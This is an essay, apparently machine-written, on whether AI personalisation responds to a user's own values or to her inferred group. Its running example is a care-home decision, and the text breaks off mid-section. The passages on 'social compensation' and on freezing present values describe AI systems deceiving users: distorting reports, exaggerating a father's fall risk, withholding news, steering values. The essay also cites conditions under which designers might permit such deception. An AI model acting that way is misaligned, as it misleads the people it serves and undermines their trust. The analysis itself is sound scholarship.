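# Whether AI Systems Can Respond to Individual Values Rather Than Inferred Group Membership

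## What it means to respond to a person and not to her class

Personalisation is any method that makes an AI system's output depend on which user it serves. Online shops and streaming services have long worked this way. Conversational assistants built on large language models now do so too, drawing on a user's profile, her earlier conversations or her manner of writing. Developers seldom have much evidence about any one user but have plenty about others, so they usually treat her as typical of the people who resemble her. These may be people of her age or country, users with a similar history, or members of a type to which the system assigns her with some probability.

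A system that infers people's values from their class can guess their answers rather well, but it may not respond to any of them individually. *Predictive accuracy* is how often a system guesses a person's answers correctly, by whatever method. *Individual responsiveness* means that evidence of a person's own values changes the output even when her class stays the same, and can override what her class suggests.

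### The care-home question

A woman asks an assistant whether she should move her father, who can no longer manage alone, into a care home. Her location and phrasing suggest she comes from a community where most people keep their parents at home, but she gives most weight to what her father wants. He may want to stay where he is, or may prefer a care home to depending on his daughter.

In 2019, the World Values Survey (2024) asked people in Taiwan a question close to hers, whether it is children's duty to take care of an ill parent. 21.3% agreed strongly, 53.3% agreed, 12.8% neither agreed nor disagreed and 12.6% disagreed. If her community is similar, it has a clear majority view that about one person in four does not share. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) make the general point in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that consensus is not assured even within a single community.

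European data give a better idea of how well a label predicts a person's values. Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka (2024), in *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility*, analysed the answers of 34,091 people in 21 countries to the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". On a scale from 1 to 5, national averages ran from 2.59 in Finland to 4.19 in Croatia, so knowing someone's country does help predict their answer. But differences between countries made up only about 21% of the variance, and the rest was between people in the same country. Accounting for sex, age, education, employment, foreign background, religiosity and attitudes to gender roles reduced the unexplained variance within countries from 0.78 to 0.73, or by about 6%. Some of the remaining variance is surely noise, since people answer surveys carelessly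 or differently from one day to the next. Even so, a system with all those labels would predict differences between Croatians' answers only slightly better than a system with none.

The labels can also pull apart. Hess, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *You will take care of me when I am old*, found that women support the duty less than men do, so the woman's sex points faintly away from where her location points. (Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among the many groups to which one person belongs the reference class problem.)

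The survey item differs from her question in another way. Kääriäinen and colleagues caution that agreement with the statement expresses a broad moral view and may not show whether someone is ready to provide the care. Agreement also doesn't show what would settle the matter for her, since she could agree that children owe their parents care and still think that her father decides what form it takes. It therefore helps to distinguish three terms. A *preference* is her ranking of options or choice between them, such as this care home over the spare room. Her *individual values* are what she believes matters and would give as her reasons, here her father's say over his own life. An *interest* is whatever makes her situation go better or worse, such as her sleep or her job, whether or not she thinks about it.

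### Sources of information about a user

An assistant that is to answer her has, broadly, five places to look.

| Source | What it contains | What it suggests in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | Everybody's judgments, pooled | A general answer about safety, cost and family strain |
| Demographic group | People who share a recorded attribute, such as country or age | Keep him at home |
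| Inferred class | A category to which the system assigns her from her data, usually with a probability | Probably "family-minded", so keep him at home |
| Her past choices | What she has picked, rated or asked about before | Perhaps nothing about fathers at all |
| Her own statement | What she says matters to her | Find out what he wants |

A system can infer a user's class from her phrasing, and that class, unlike a demographic group, may not match any group she would recognise. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks whether speaking a particular language is enough to imply anything about a user's identity and values. It also separates three tasks that are easy to confuse: adapting to a user from some country, playing the part of a person from there, and predicting how such a person would answer. Only the first is an attempt to help the user. For systems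 that process users' voices, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) treats adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only on explicit request, because inferring preferences from either can be stereotyping.

Past choices are better evidence, but they also have limits. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that people don't necessarily endorse what they engage with and cannot select a viewpoint that nobody offered them. The woman may have spent last month reading about night nurses only because she was tired. Some developers condense a record of past choices into a *value profile*, a short text describing a person's values, which she may also write herself. Many methods combine these sources of evidence. Shrinkage models start from a group's average and move towards her own record as it grows, while mixture models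 treat her as partly each of several types.

### Three checks

Let *f*(*q*, *c*, *v*) be the system's answer, where *q* is the question, *c* is the class the system assigns to the user and *v* is its evidence about her own values. From here on, this report calls a system individually responsive if it passes three checks.

- *Same class, different values.* Two users share *c* and differ in *v*, and they get different answers: *f*(*q*, *c*, *v*₁) ≠ *f*(*q*, *c*, *v*₂). The woman's neighbour, who believes that a child's duty settles the matter, should not get the reply she gets.
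- *Label swap.* Only the class changes, and the answer stays the same: *f*(*q*, *c*₁, *v*) = *f*(*q*, *c*₂, *v*). If the woman wrote from Helsinki with the same account of what matters to her, the advice should rest on the same considerations.
- *Correction.* She tells the system that it has assumed wrongly, and from then on the answer follows *v* wherever *v* and *c* conflict.

A system that answered at random would also give the two neighbours different replies, so the replies have to differ in ways that match how the neighbours differ. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about steering a model towards a group, where the answers can move away from the default without becoming faithful to the people in that group. Their remedy is to measure how far the default and adapted answers each lie from independent human evidence, and to give credit only for the reduction in distance. For a single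 user, that evidence would be her own judgments, collected separately.

Another complication with the label swap is that a location conveys facts as well as stereotypes. Kääriäinen and colleagues found that the availability and perceived quality of formal care explained about 71% of the variation between countries in support for the duty. An answer for Helsinki should mention different services from an answer for Zagreb, but the weight given to her father's wishes should stay the same. If *v* is empty, because she has written one line and the system has no record of her, nothing keeps that weight from changing with the label. The system must then rely on the label and fail the test, give everybody the same reply, or ask her.

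A system that merely repeats her opinions would pass the correction check. The checks test only whether her values affect the answer, not whether the advice is good or whether what she says in a hurry is what she would say on reflection.

### Predicting well and failing every check

The crudest system that could handle her question would read the user's location and return the majority view there. In China in 2018, the World Values Survey (2023) found that 62% of respondents agreed strongly and 36.2% agreed that children have a duty to look after an ill parent. A system that answered "agree" for every respondent would have been right about 98% of the time, using only their country. In a community like Taiwan's, it would still be right about three-quarters of the time.

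The system fails all three checks, although its accuracy looks respectable. It gives the woman and her neighbour the same reply because they live in the same place. It reverses its reply to her if she writes from Finland. When she explains that her father's wishes matter most, the reply stays the same because the system doesn't use her explanation.

A reply based on her location can still be right about her. If her father wants to stay at home, that reply and one based on her values would both tell her to keep him there, and a test that scored only the final recommendation would not distinguish them. If he changed his mind, only the reply based on her values would change. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for organisations. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed an organisation's policy produced similarly accurate outputs,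 so accuracy alone may not show which values a model is applying.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models using 1,000 respondents to an international values survey. The study gave each model the respondents' demographic profiles and compared its answers to 55 questions with each respondent's own. The profiles raised the average correlation between the two in five of the seven models, but they also drew the models' answers towards the middle of the group. For 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's midpoint than the respondent's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when another member of the same group stood in for the model. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. Some of it reflects the limits of labels more than a fault in these particular models, since the middle of the group is the best guess for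 anyone who knows only a person's label.

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, all seven models moved away from the group's middle, GPT-5.1 from 80.8% to 32.4%. But GPT-5.1's correlation with the users' own answers also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones. With no information about the user, it had been 0.584. Its answers therefore became less typical of the group without becoming more like the user's. This may be because language models wrote the conversations from the demographic profiles, so they contained little about the real respondents. In a comparison using 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group, but the comparison did not measure closeness to the user. The study did not test conversations about family matters.

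### Why training yields one shared target

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further on human judgments, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as the contractors would, and then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

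The usual reward model rests on a simple formula. The probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂, given prompt *x*, is

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂ | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The score depends on the prompt and the answer. It has no term for who is asking or who is judging. If three-quarters of the contractors preferred "keep him at home" and a quarter preferred "ask him", training would settle on a score gap of about 1.1 in favour of "keep him at home" (the natural logarithm of 3), and further training would push the model that way for every user who typed the same words. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) states the assumption outright: all humans have the same preference over a given set of answers. A position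 paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), objects that the result suits a hypothetical average user who may match no real person.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their contractors and researchers. A shared target can still be a good one. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. People agree that an assistant should follow instructions and not invent facts, but they agree less about how much weight a father's wishes should carry. The formula can also take account of an individual's values, because *x* includes everything the user types. If the woman writes that her father's wishes come first, the score can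 depend on that, but the shared target still applies to anything she doesn't mention.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Researchers who regard the single target as a mistake use the term *pluralistic alignment* for work that aims to represent differing human values instead of averaging them into one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that fitting models to an average preference treats human variation as noise. It also offers early evidence that such training narrows a model's answers. On an opinion survey, the distance between the spread of answers from Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and the spread from Americans grew from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. Nearly all the other models compared moved the same way. The paper's lasting contribution is its definitions of three different aims.

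*Overton pluralism* is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model meets this standard if its response covers every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a large share of people would agree with it. The woman would get the duty view, the view that her father should decide, and perhaps the view that a carer's own health sets the limit. She might find that useful, but her neighbour would get the same response.

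*Steerable pluralism* asks a model to follow a specified value, perspective or group faithfully. This is the closest to her case, but whether the model responds to her depends on what is specified. It does if it is given "her father's wishes come first", in her own words, but it returns to the majority view if it is given "a person from her region". Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can hide differences among the people they describe.

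Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. For a population like Taiwan's, about 75 replies in 100 would affirm the duty and about 13 would deny it. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it means that chance decides which reply the woman sees.

Wu and Bodhwani treat individual personalisation as separate from these three aims. They argue that correctly predicting one user's preferences is no evidence that a system covers the disagreement in a population, and that a well-calibrated population model may still answer any given user badly. Even methods that model people one by one can serve a collective purpose. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that estimate the judgment of each member of a "jury" separately, then combine those judgments through a welfare function into a single score for each answer. A user on the jury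 would have her view counted, but she would still get the answer that scored best for the jury as a whole.

A small calculation by Wu and Bodhwani shows that a model can be right about a population and wrong about the groups within it. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that reverses the two is wrong about both groups but still predicts 0.5 overall, which is exactly right for the population. Likewise, a system could exactly reproduce the share of each answer in the woman's community while giving her the neighbour's answer and the neighbour hers.

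## Philosophical arguments about what a person's own values are

Developers need some idea of what values are before they can collect evidence of a person's values, the *v* of the three checks, but they seldom spell one out. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample may overstate how common this is, because they drew it from papers citing four influential works, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback.

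Philosophers and economists have proposed at least four things an AI system might track: what a person chooses, which of their desires they endorse, what they would want if better informed, and the reasons they would give.

### What her choices reveal

Economists who work with *revealed preferences* infer what people want from what they choose. If a woman has turned down several care-home places for her father, they infer that she prefers to keep him at home. The approach suits engineers, who have plenty of records of choices, and it doesn't depend on how well people describe themselves.

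Most methods allow for some error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the commonest model, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]).

*U* is utility, a number for how much she wants an outcome, and E[*U*(*c*)] is the utility she can expect from *c*. β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large. With two options, the formula becomes the logistic one that reward models use.

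Suppose she picks home care over a care home three times out of four. The formula then gives only the product of β and the gap in utility, which is about 1.1. A gap of 1.1 with β = 1 fits her choices, but so does a gap of 11 with β = 0.1. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she is a careful person with a slight preference or a careless one with a strong preference. If β can be negative, the same choices also fit a woman who wants the care home but tends to pick the opposite of what she wants. That reading is implausible, but the choices alone don't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out such readings.

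Choices also depend on beliefs. She may have refused the places because she wrongly thought her father would have to share a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection to inferring desires from behaviour: if tending to do something were enough for wanting to do it, a woman who stutters would want to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a theory on which someone desires an outcome if she is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about. This theory avoids the conclusion about stuttering, but it means a system would have to know a person's beliefs before it could learn much from her choices. The system would also have to know her circumstances. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people often act against their values because of situational constraints or trade-offs between values, and that developers may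 not have this information about the individuals in their data.

### Desires she endorses

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires that move a person from those she wants to be moved by. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do something and a *second-order desire* as a desire to have some first-order desire. Someone has a *second-order volition* if she wants a particular desire to be the one that makes her act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting some other desire to move him. A *wanton* addict also takes it, but has no view about which of his desires should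 move him.

Suppose the woman keeps her father at home mainly because she dreads her neighbours' gossip, and she wishes that dread didn't influence her. An assistant that learned from her choices would help her avoid gossip. On Frankfurt's account, it should give more weight to the motive she wants to act on, which is her concern for what her father wants.

Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority unless the woman identifies with it as well. A second objection concerns the desire's origin. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might well approve of the desires that move them. Likewise, the woman might endorse her sense of duty only because nobody ever let her question it. But nobody chooses their own upbringing, so an unchosen origin can't be enough to disqualify a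 value. A conviction may be hers because of the part it plays in her life, whether or not she adopted it freely.

### What she would want if informed

On another view, a person's values are whatever she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system might estimate this by modeling the user as someone with limited time and attention, treating some of her choices as mistakes, and giving more weight to decisions she had deliberated over at length.

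This approach works well for the shared room. If she would accept the place on learning that her father would have a room of his own, we can infer little about her values from her refusals. Other facts are harder to supply in advance, because she can't know what it is like to nurse a parent for three years until she has done it. By then she may care about different things, so her later self may not simply be a better-informed version of the woman who is asking now.

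In practice, an assistant could also set aside anything she said by claiming that she would say the opposite if she were better informed, and she could not prove that claim wrong. The assistant would then fail the correction check while appearing to act on her behalf. The obvious safeguard is to give her the missing fact and ask again.

### Reasons she can give and revise

Watson himself holds that freedom depends on a person's practical judgment about what is worth wanting. Her values are then what she would describe, when calm and honest with herself, as part of a good and defensible life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model how such values lead to a choice, in a process they call *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. A person judges her options by each of several concepts that matter to her, weighs those judgments against one another as far as she can, and acts on the result. The woman might judge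 home care better for her father's independence but worse for her sleep, and decide that his independence matters more.

Many of the concepts people use to express their values, such as "cruel" and "honest", are *thick*, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. "Better" is *thin* because it evaluates but describes very little. A preference is thin in this sense, since it shows which option someone favoured after weighing them but not the considerations they weighed. Suppose a woman is arranging care for her father. If an assistant knows only that she prefers home care to one particular care home, it has little basis for advising her about a sheltered flat or a month's trial stay. If it knows her reason, it can tell her to find out whether her father would like either of them.

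She can also revise a reason in a way that no record of her past choices contains. Suppose she realises that her father says he wants to stay only because he thinks it will please her. She may then change "do what he says" to "do what he would choose if he weren't worried about me".

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson gives no criteria for deciding which values are rational. If values need reasons behind them as desires do, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. Another worry is that people make up reasons after they decide. The woman may cite her father's wishes when the gossip moved her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify an action even if they didn't cause it. That seems enough for an assistant, which can help with her next decision without explaining what caused the last one. A stated reason also gives her something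 to dispute when the advice goes wrong. Of the four accounts, this one therefore fits individual responsiveness best, although it favours people who are good at explaining themselves.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a cluster of views common in AI research *preferentist*. For a single user, the preferentist view is that an aligned system acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. They object to this view on several grounds besides thinness.

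One argument is that people's preferences have gaps. Suppose a woman can't say whether home care or a care home is better for her father, and the care home then offers him a room with a garden. She prefers that room to the ordinary one, but she still can't rank it against home care. If she had considered the original options exactly equal, she would now prefer the care home. A utility function gives every option a number, so it must either rank any two options or treat them as equal, and it can't represent her preferences. Li cites two decision experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

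Defenders of utility theory reply that anyone with such gaps in her ranking can trade her way into a loss. She could give up the garden room for home care, since she ranks neither higher, and then give up home care for the ordinary room for the same reason, leaving her with a room she likes less than the one she started with. But she can avoid this by refusing to end up with anything worse than an option she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with those who think rationality doesn't require a complete ranking.

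They also object that preferences shift between contexts. Someone shopping for groceries will readily trade quality against price, and a single score may represent her well. But an assistant can't infer from that score how she would trade her father's safety against his independence. Some preferences, such as a wish to hurt somebody, are also unacceptable, so satisfying preferences can't be what makes a system aligned.

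In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that a system should do what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this target is too abstract to build into a system and propose the narrower standard of meeting the norms of its role. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user values, and helps her understand hard choices while leaving them to her. It also puts her values ahead of a passing request and respects other people. They add that existing training already works more like this than its description suggests, because a contractor who judges which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard of helpfulness rather than saying what he would want for himself.

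The best reply for preferences is that the critics define them too narrowly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who defends them as the target in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about. On this reading, the woman's ranking already includes her father's wishes, her promises and her moral commitments, so "values" add nothing further. Defenders can also give a system several scores instead of one, and correct preferences for missing information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept all of these as improvements, as well as ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks.

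Much of this dispute is about words, but part of it is substantive. A person's choices don't reveal a ranking of everything she cares about, and nobody can extend such a ranking to new options without knowing the reasons behind it. Defenders of preference rankings can fairly ask who sets the norms for a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society must settle them collectively, so a shared standard could override a user's own preferences. But the standard they describe includes learning what each user values, so an assistant would still have to respond to individuals to a large extent.

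### Adapted, constructed and changing preferences

People often stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to want what one can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the problem for people living in poverty or under oppressive customs, who may say they are content because they have given up expecting more. Similarly, a woman who left her job to care for someone may say she doesn't want to go back, when nobody has ever offered to share the care.

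Adaptation is a clear reason not to infer her values from her behaviour. It is a weaker reason not to treat her stated values as final, since she may sincerely endorse an adapted preference. Li reports a similar worry from *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), that systems which follow thin values may turn the results of manipulation, addiction or unequal power into norms. But adaptation doesn't justify inferring her values from her group, because other women in her community have had the same lack of options and may have adapted in the same way. Nor can an assistant safely assume that she has adapted because women like her often do, since that is also an inference from her group. It can tell her about respite care and see whether her answer changes.

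A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home may have no preference until somebody asks. If an assistant begins with "Would you feel guilty if he moved?", she may settle on keeping him at home. If it begins with "Where does he sleep best?", she may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the interaction itself helps to construct them. This is a strong objection to treating clicks or survey answers as evidence of a ranking she already had, but a weaker objection to the idea that AI can respond to her individual values, because she may have firm values without having ranked her options. For example, she can be certain that her father's wishes matter most and still have no idea which care home would best meet them.

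The objection is more serious if even her values form during the conversation. An assistant could lead her to a value, respond to it faithfully and pass all three checks. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a test of whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects her agency from one that gets her agreement by shaping what she wants. An evaluator would have to record her values before the assistant could influence them, or vary the order of the questions and see whether her answers change.

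Values also change over time. The informed-preference account can accommodate changes that come from learning, as when she discovers that her father is lonely at home and revises her view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it can't account for drift, deliberate change or a transforming experience, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. After a year of nursing him, she may have come to value the closeness more than the career she once meant to protect. Her old choices are then poor evidence of her values, which counts against inferring them from behaviour. A system can still respond to her values as they change, but it also needs a way to choose between her present and future values when a decision made now, such as selling her father's house, will bind her later.

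### Freezing present values

An AI system that knew a user's values exactly could still harm her by serving them. Suppose an assistant is scored on how well it satisfies, in every future month, the values she has today. If news of her father's loneliness would change those values, passing it on would lower the expected score, so training would favour withholding it. If the assistant were instead scored on satisfying whatever values she has at the time, training would favour steering her towards values that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that avoiding such influence requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value, and that it isn't obvious how to do so. The danger is smaller for an assistant that answers her current question and doesn't try to optimise her future.

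A milder form can occur without optimisation. Suppose she tells the assistant in March that duty to parents comes first, and it stores the remark in a value profile and still bases its advice on it in October. *Constructive Alignment* warns that such a snapshot can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. On a larger scale, *value lock-in* is the entrenchment of one period's values so that a whole society finds them hard to revise. For a single user, the remedies are fairly ordinary. The assistant can show her the profile, let her edit it and ask now and then whether it still holds. She may even want some of her values held fixed. For example, she might ask the assistant to remind her, when she is exhausted, of what she decided when she was rested, and on Frankfurt's account that request plausibly expresses what she really wants.

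Others doubt that present values deserve such deference. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences can drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people want from AI on reflection, such as accuracy rather than flattery. Few users would object to accuracy, but for more contested aspirations, somebody has to decide what people want on reflection, and the standard still applies to users who have reflected and disagree.

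### Social compensation

Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, describe a problem that arises when a system adapts to a user but somebody else defines success. In their example, a diagnostic system is rewarded for accurate diagnoses, while the doctor using it also wants to perform interesting operations and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. Suppose a patient's condition rates 5 out of 10 and the doctor habitually adds 2 to the system's rating. If the system reports 5, she settles on 7, so a system that learns from results will learn to report 3, which leads her to the correct rating. Swaminathan and Danks call this *social compensation*, a term from psychology for team members who do extra work because they expect others to fall short.

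Let π\* be the system's best policy when its human partner acts in the best way for the external goal, *G*. Suppose she pursues a different goal, *H*. If another action then earns more reward than the one π\* selects, π\* is no longer the best policy, and training will move the system away from it. Teaching the system to pursue *H* would remove the incentive to compensate for her behavior, but Swaminathan and Danks expect the system to learn *H* only roughly, so it would still compensate to some extent.

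They call the result inevitable, but their argument supports it only where the reward depends on *G*, the user's departures are predictable and a distorted output improves the outcome. Their supporting cases are of other kinds. In one, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that satisfied the human reviewer. These cases show that training can produce deception, but not that systems compensate for their users' values in practice.

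A compensating system uses evidence of each person's values, but it uses that evidence to defeat their aims. It would give two doctors in the same hospital different reports because they value different things, so it would pass a careless version of the same-class check. A doctor who keeps falling short of her own goal may push harder, adding 4 where she used to add 2, and the system will then subtract more. Swaminathan and Danks expect the doctor in such a loop to eventually discover the adjustment. She may then see it as a betrayal and ignore the system.

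Even so, they think that designers may permit compensation, including undisclosed or deceptive compensation, when five conditions hold:

1. There is good evidence that the user's particular values harm someone, who may be the user or a third party.
2. The designers have a justified belief that a reasonable person in that position would consent if told in advance.
3. The external goal has significantly more moral weight than the user's goal, and is realistically achievable.
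4. The system compensates no more than the goal requires.
5. The system actively limits the harm that its compensation does.

They present these conditions as sufficient to justify deception and allow that others might be too. They add that nobody should deceive when there is another way to achieve the moral goal. The doctor's case could meet all five conditions, since an unnecessary operation is a serious harm and most patients would want to avoid one.

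The care-home case is much less likely to meet these conditions. Suppose a hospital runs the woman's assistant and counts it a success when her father avoids emergency admission. He wants to stay at home and she gives his wishes most weight, so the assistant learns to exaggerate his risk of falling. Avoiding admissions matters, but it is hard to argue that it matters significantly more than an old man's say over where he lives. The assistant could also tell them the true risk instead. There is also the condition about consent, but Swaminathan and Danks concede that asking for consent may undo the benefit of compensating. The designers would therefore have to judge what a reasonable person in the father's position would accept, which means relying on a view about people like him without having asked him.

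## Whether inference from groups can treat someone as an individual

To decide what a man in the father's position would accept, designers would have to generalise from other men. Sceptics about profiling think that a statistical system does the same to every user, however much data it holds about her. Put in steps, their argument is:

1. A statistical system predicts what a person values from regularities among other people.
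2. To apply a regularity to her, it has to place her in a class of people who share some feature with her.
3. Treating her according to her class is not treating her as an individual.
4. So no statistical system can treat her as an individual.

Criminal lawyers have long argued over a version of this question. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, describes the inference behind the tools that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool identifies a feature of the defendant, such as an early first arrest, calculates how often past offenders with that feature were arrested again, and gives him the same odds. An early model, built for Chicago's parole boards in 1933, sorted prisoners into nine rough groups by traits such as marital status and work history. Later tools use far more data, but Jorgensen points out that their predictions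 still rest on how other people behaved. An assistant reasons the same way if it gives the woman a three-in-four chance of deciding by duty because three-quarters of her community do.

### The reference class problem

Such an assistant cannot easily be made to describe her and nobody else just by giving it more facts. The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1876) with the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to many classes, including Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and consumptives, and the death rate differs from one class to another. Nothing about Smith determines which rate is his.

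Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that most theories of probability face some version of this problem. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is fifty and another given that he has consumption, but no unconditional chance of his own. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because anyone who has to act on a probability must still decide what to take as given.

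American judges faced that practical problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips but caught on only one. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, which the trial court first estimated by multiplying the one load by eight. The appeal court rejected this estimate and sent the case back, and prosecutors then offered figures for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. They could as easily have used figures for all smugglers at that airport, or for Nigerian smugglers at every airport. The appeal court rejected the estimate based on these figures too, and Judge Newman wrote that they related to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically.

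Adding attributes makes the class smaller without getting rid of it. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 classes, and thirty-three define about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. The woman might then be alone in her class, leaving the system nobody else in it to learn from. The system would have to rely on people who resemble her in some respects, and it needs data about everyone else to find out which respects matter. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed using the class of cases that share every feature that makes a difference to the outcome. The rule works well for valuing houses, where bathrooms matter and the owner's eye colour doesn't, but a valuer learns which features matter from the sales of other houses.

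Placing someone in a more narrowly defined group does not always give a better prediction. Jorgensen reports that COMPAS, a risk tool used in several American states, draws on up to 137 features of a defendant's file and is correct about 68% of the time. A predictor with seven features did about as well, and so did one that used only age and number of previous convictions.

Kohl and Eisler (2021), in *The Pixelated Person*, extend the point to systems that use only a person's own record. They argue that one person's digital trail means nothing until somebody compares it with other people's. The woman's searches for night nurses suggest worry only because most people never make such searches. Predicting from her record also assumes that she will go on as before, which Kohl and Eisler regard as stereotyping her by her own past. The court made the same assumption in Shonubi's first sentence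 when it took one trip as typical of the other seven.

### People generalise too

The sceptics' first two steps therefore look sound, but they also apply to how people understand each other. A friend who has known the woman for twenty years interprets her silence on the telephone by what silence has usually meant, both from her and from others. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, calls profiling a universal feature of human thought and thinks biased computational profiling differs from ordinary prejudice mainly in its scale and predictive power. If the sceptics' argument succeeds, no friend or doctor has ever treated anyone as an individual.

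Anyone who thinks that judging people by their group is always wrong faces a related difficulty, which Beeghly (2018) calls the *problem of absurdity* in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*. In her example, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a crowded shop sees somebody in a uniform and expects help. The child judges a stranger entirely by an apparent group, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. The sceptics' third step therefore can't be a moral objection as it stands.

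Sceptics could accept the result and say that nobody ever treats anyone as an individual, but then we would have no name for the obvious difference between the friend and a stranger who knows only where the woman lives. A better reply is that the friend can listen to her when she says that her father's wishes come first, whereas a system can only reclassify her as one of the people who say such things.

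This reply doesn't distinguish between two uses of general knowledge. A language model learned what "my father's wishes come first" means from other people's sentences, and so did the friend. That knowledge helps each of them understand her without determining what they conclude about her values. But if the system uses knowledge of what people in her region think instead of her statement, that knowledge determines its conclusion. An assistant can therefore use what it learned from millions of other people to understand her evidence, and still change its answer when that evidence changes, even if her class doesn't.

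The sceptics have a good point about interpretation. If she writes "I want what's best for him", an assistant might take her to mean that he should stay at home if she writes from one country, but that she is open to a care home if she writes from another. Her location would then decide the reply, even though her words seemed to guide it. The label swap can expose this, but only if somebody runs it on ambiguous statements as well as clear ones. The argument shows that a system can use a person's own words without responding to her as an individual, but it doesn't show that such responsiveness is impossible.

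### Using all the relevant information

If generalising isn't wrong in itself, an account of treating people as individuals needs another explanation of what is wrong. Beeghly quotes a definition from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011). On his view, someone treats a person as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to them informs how they treat her. That information may be statistical or not, so it includes both her region and anything she says.

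Munch and Knudsen give an example of failure under this definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. A head of admissions glances at an application from a man called Muhammad and discards it without using the CV in front of him, because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate.

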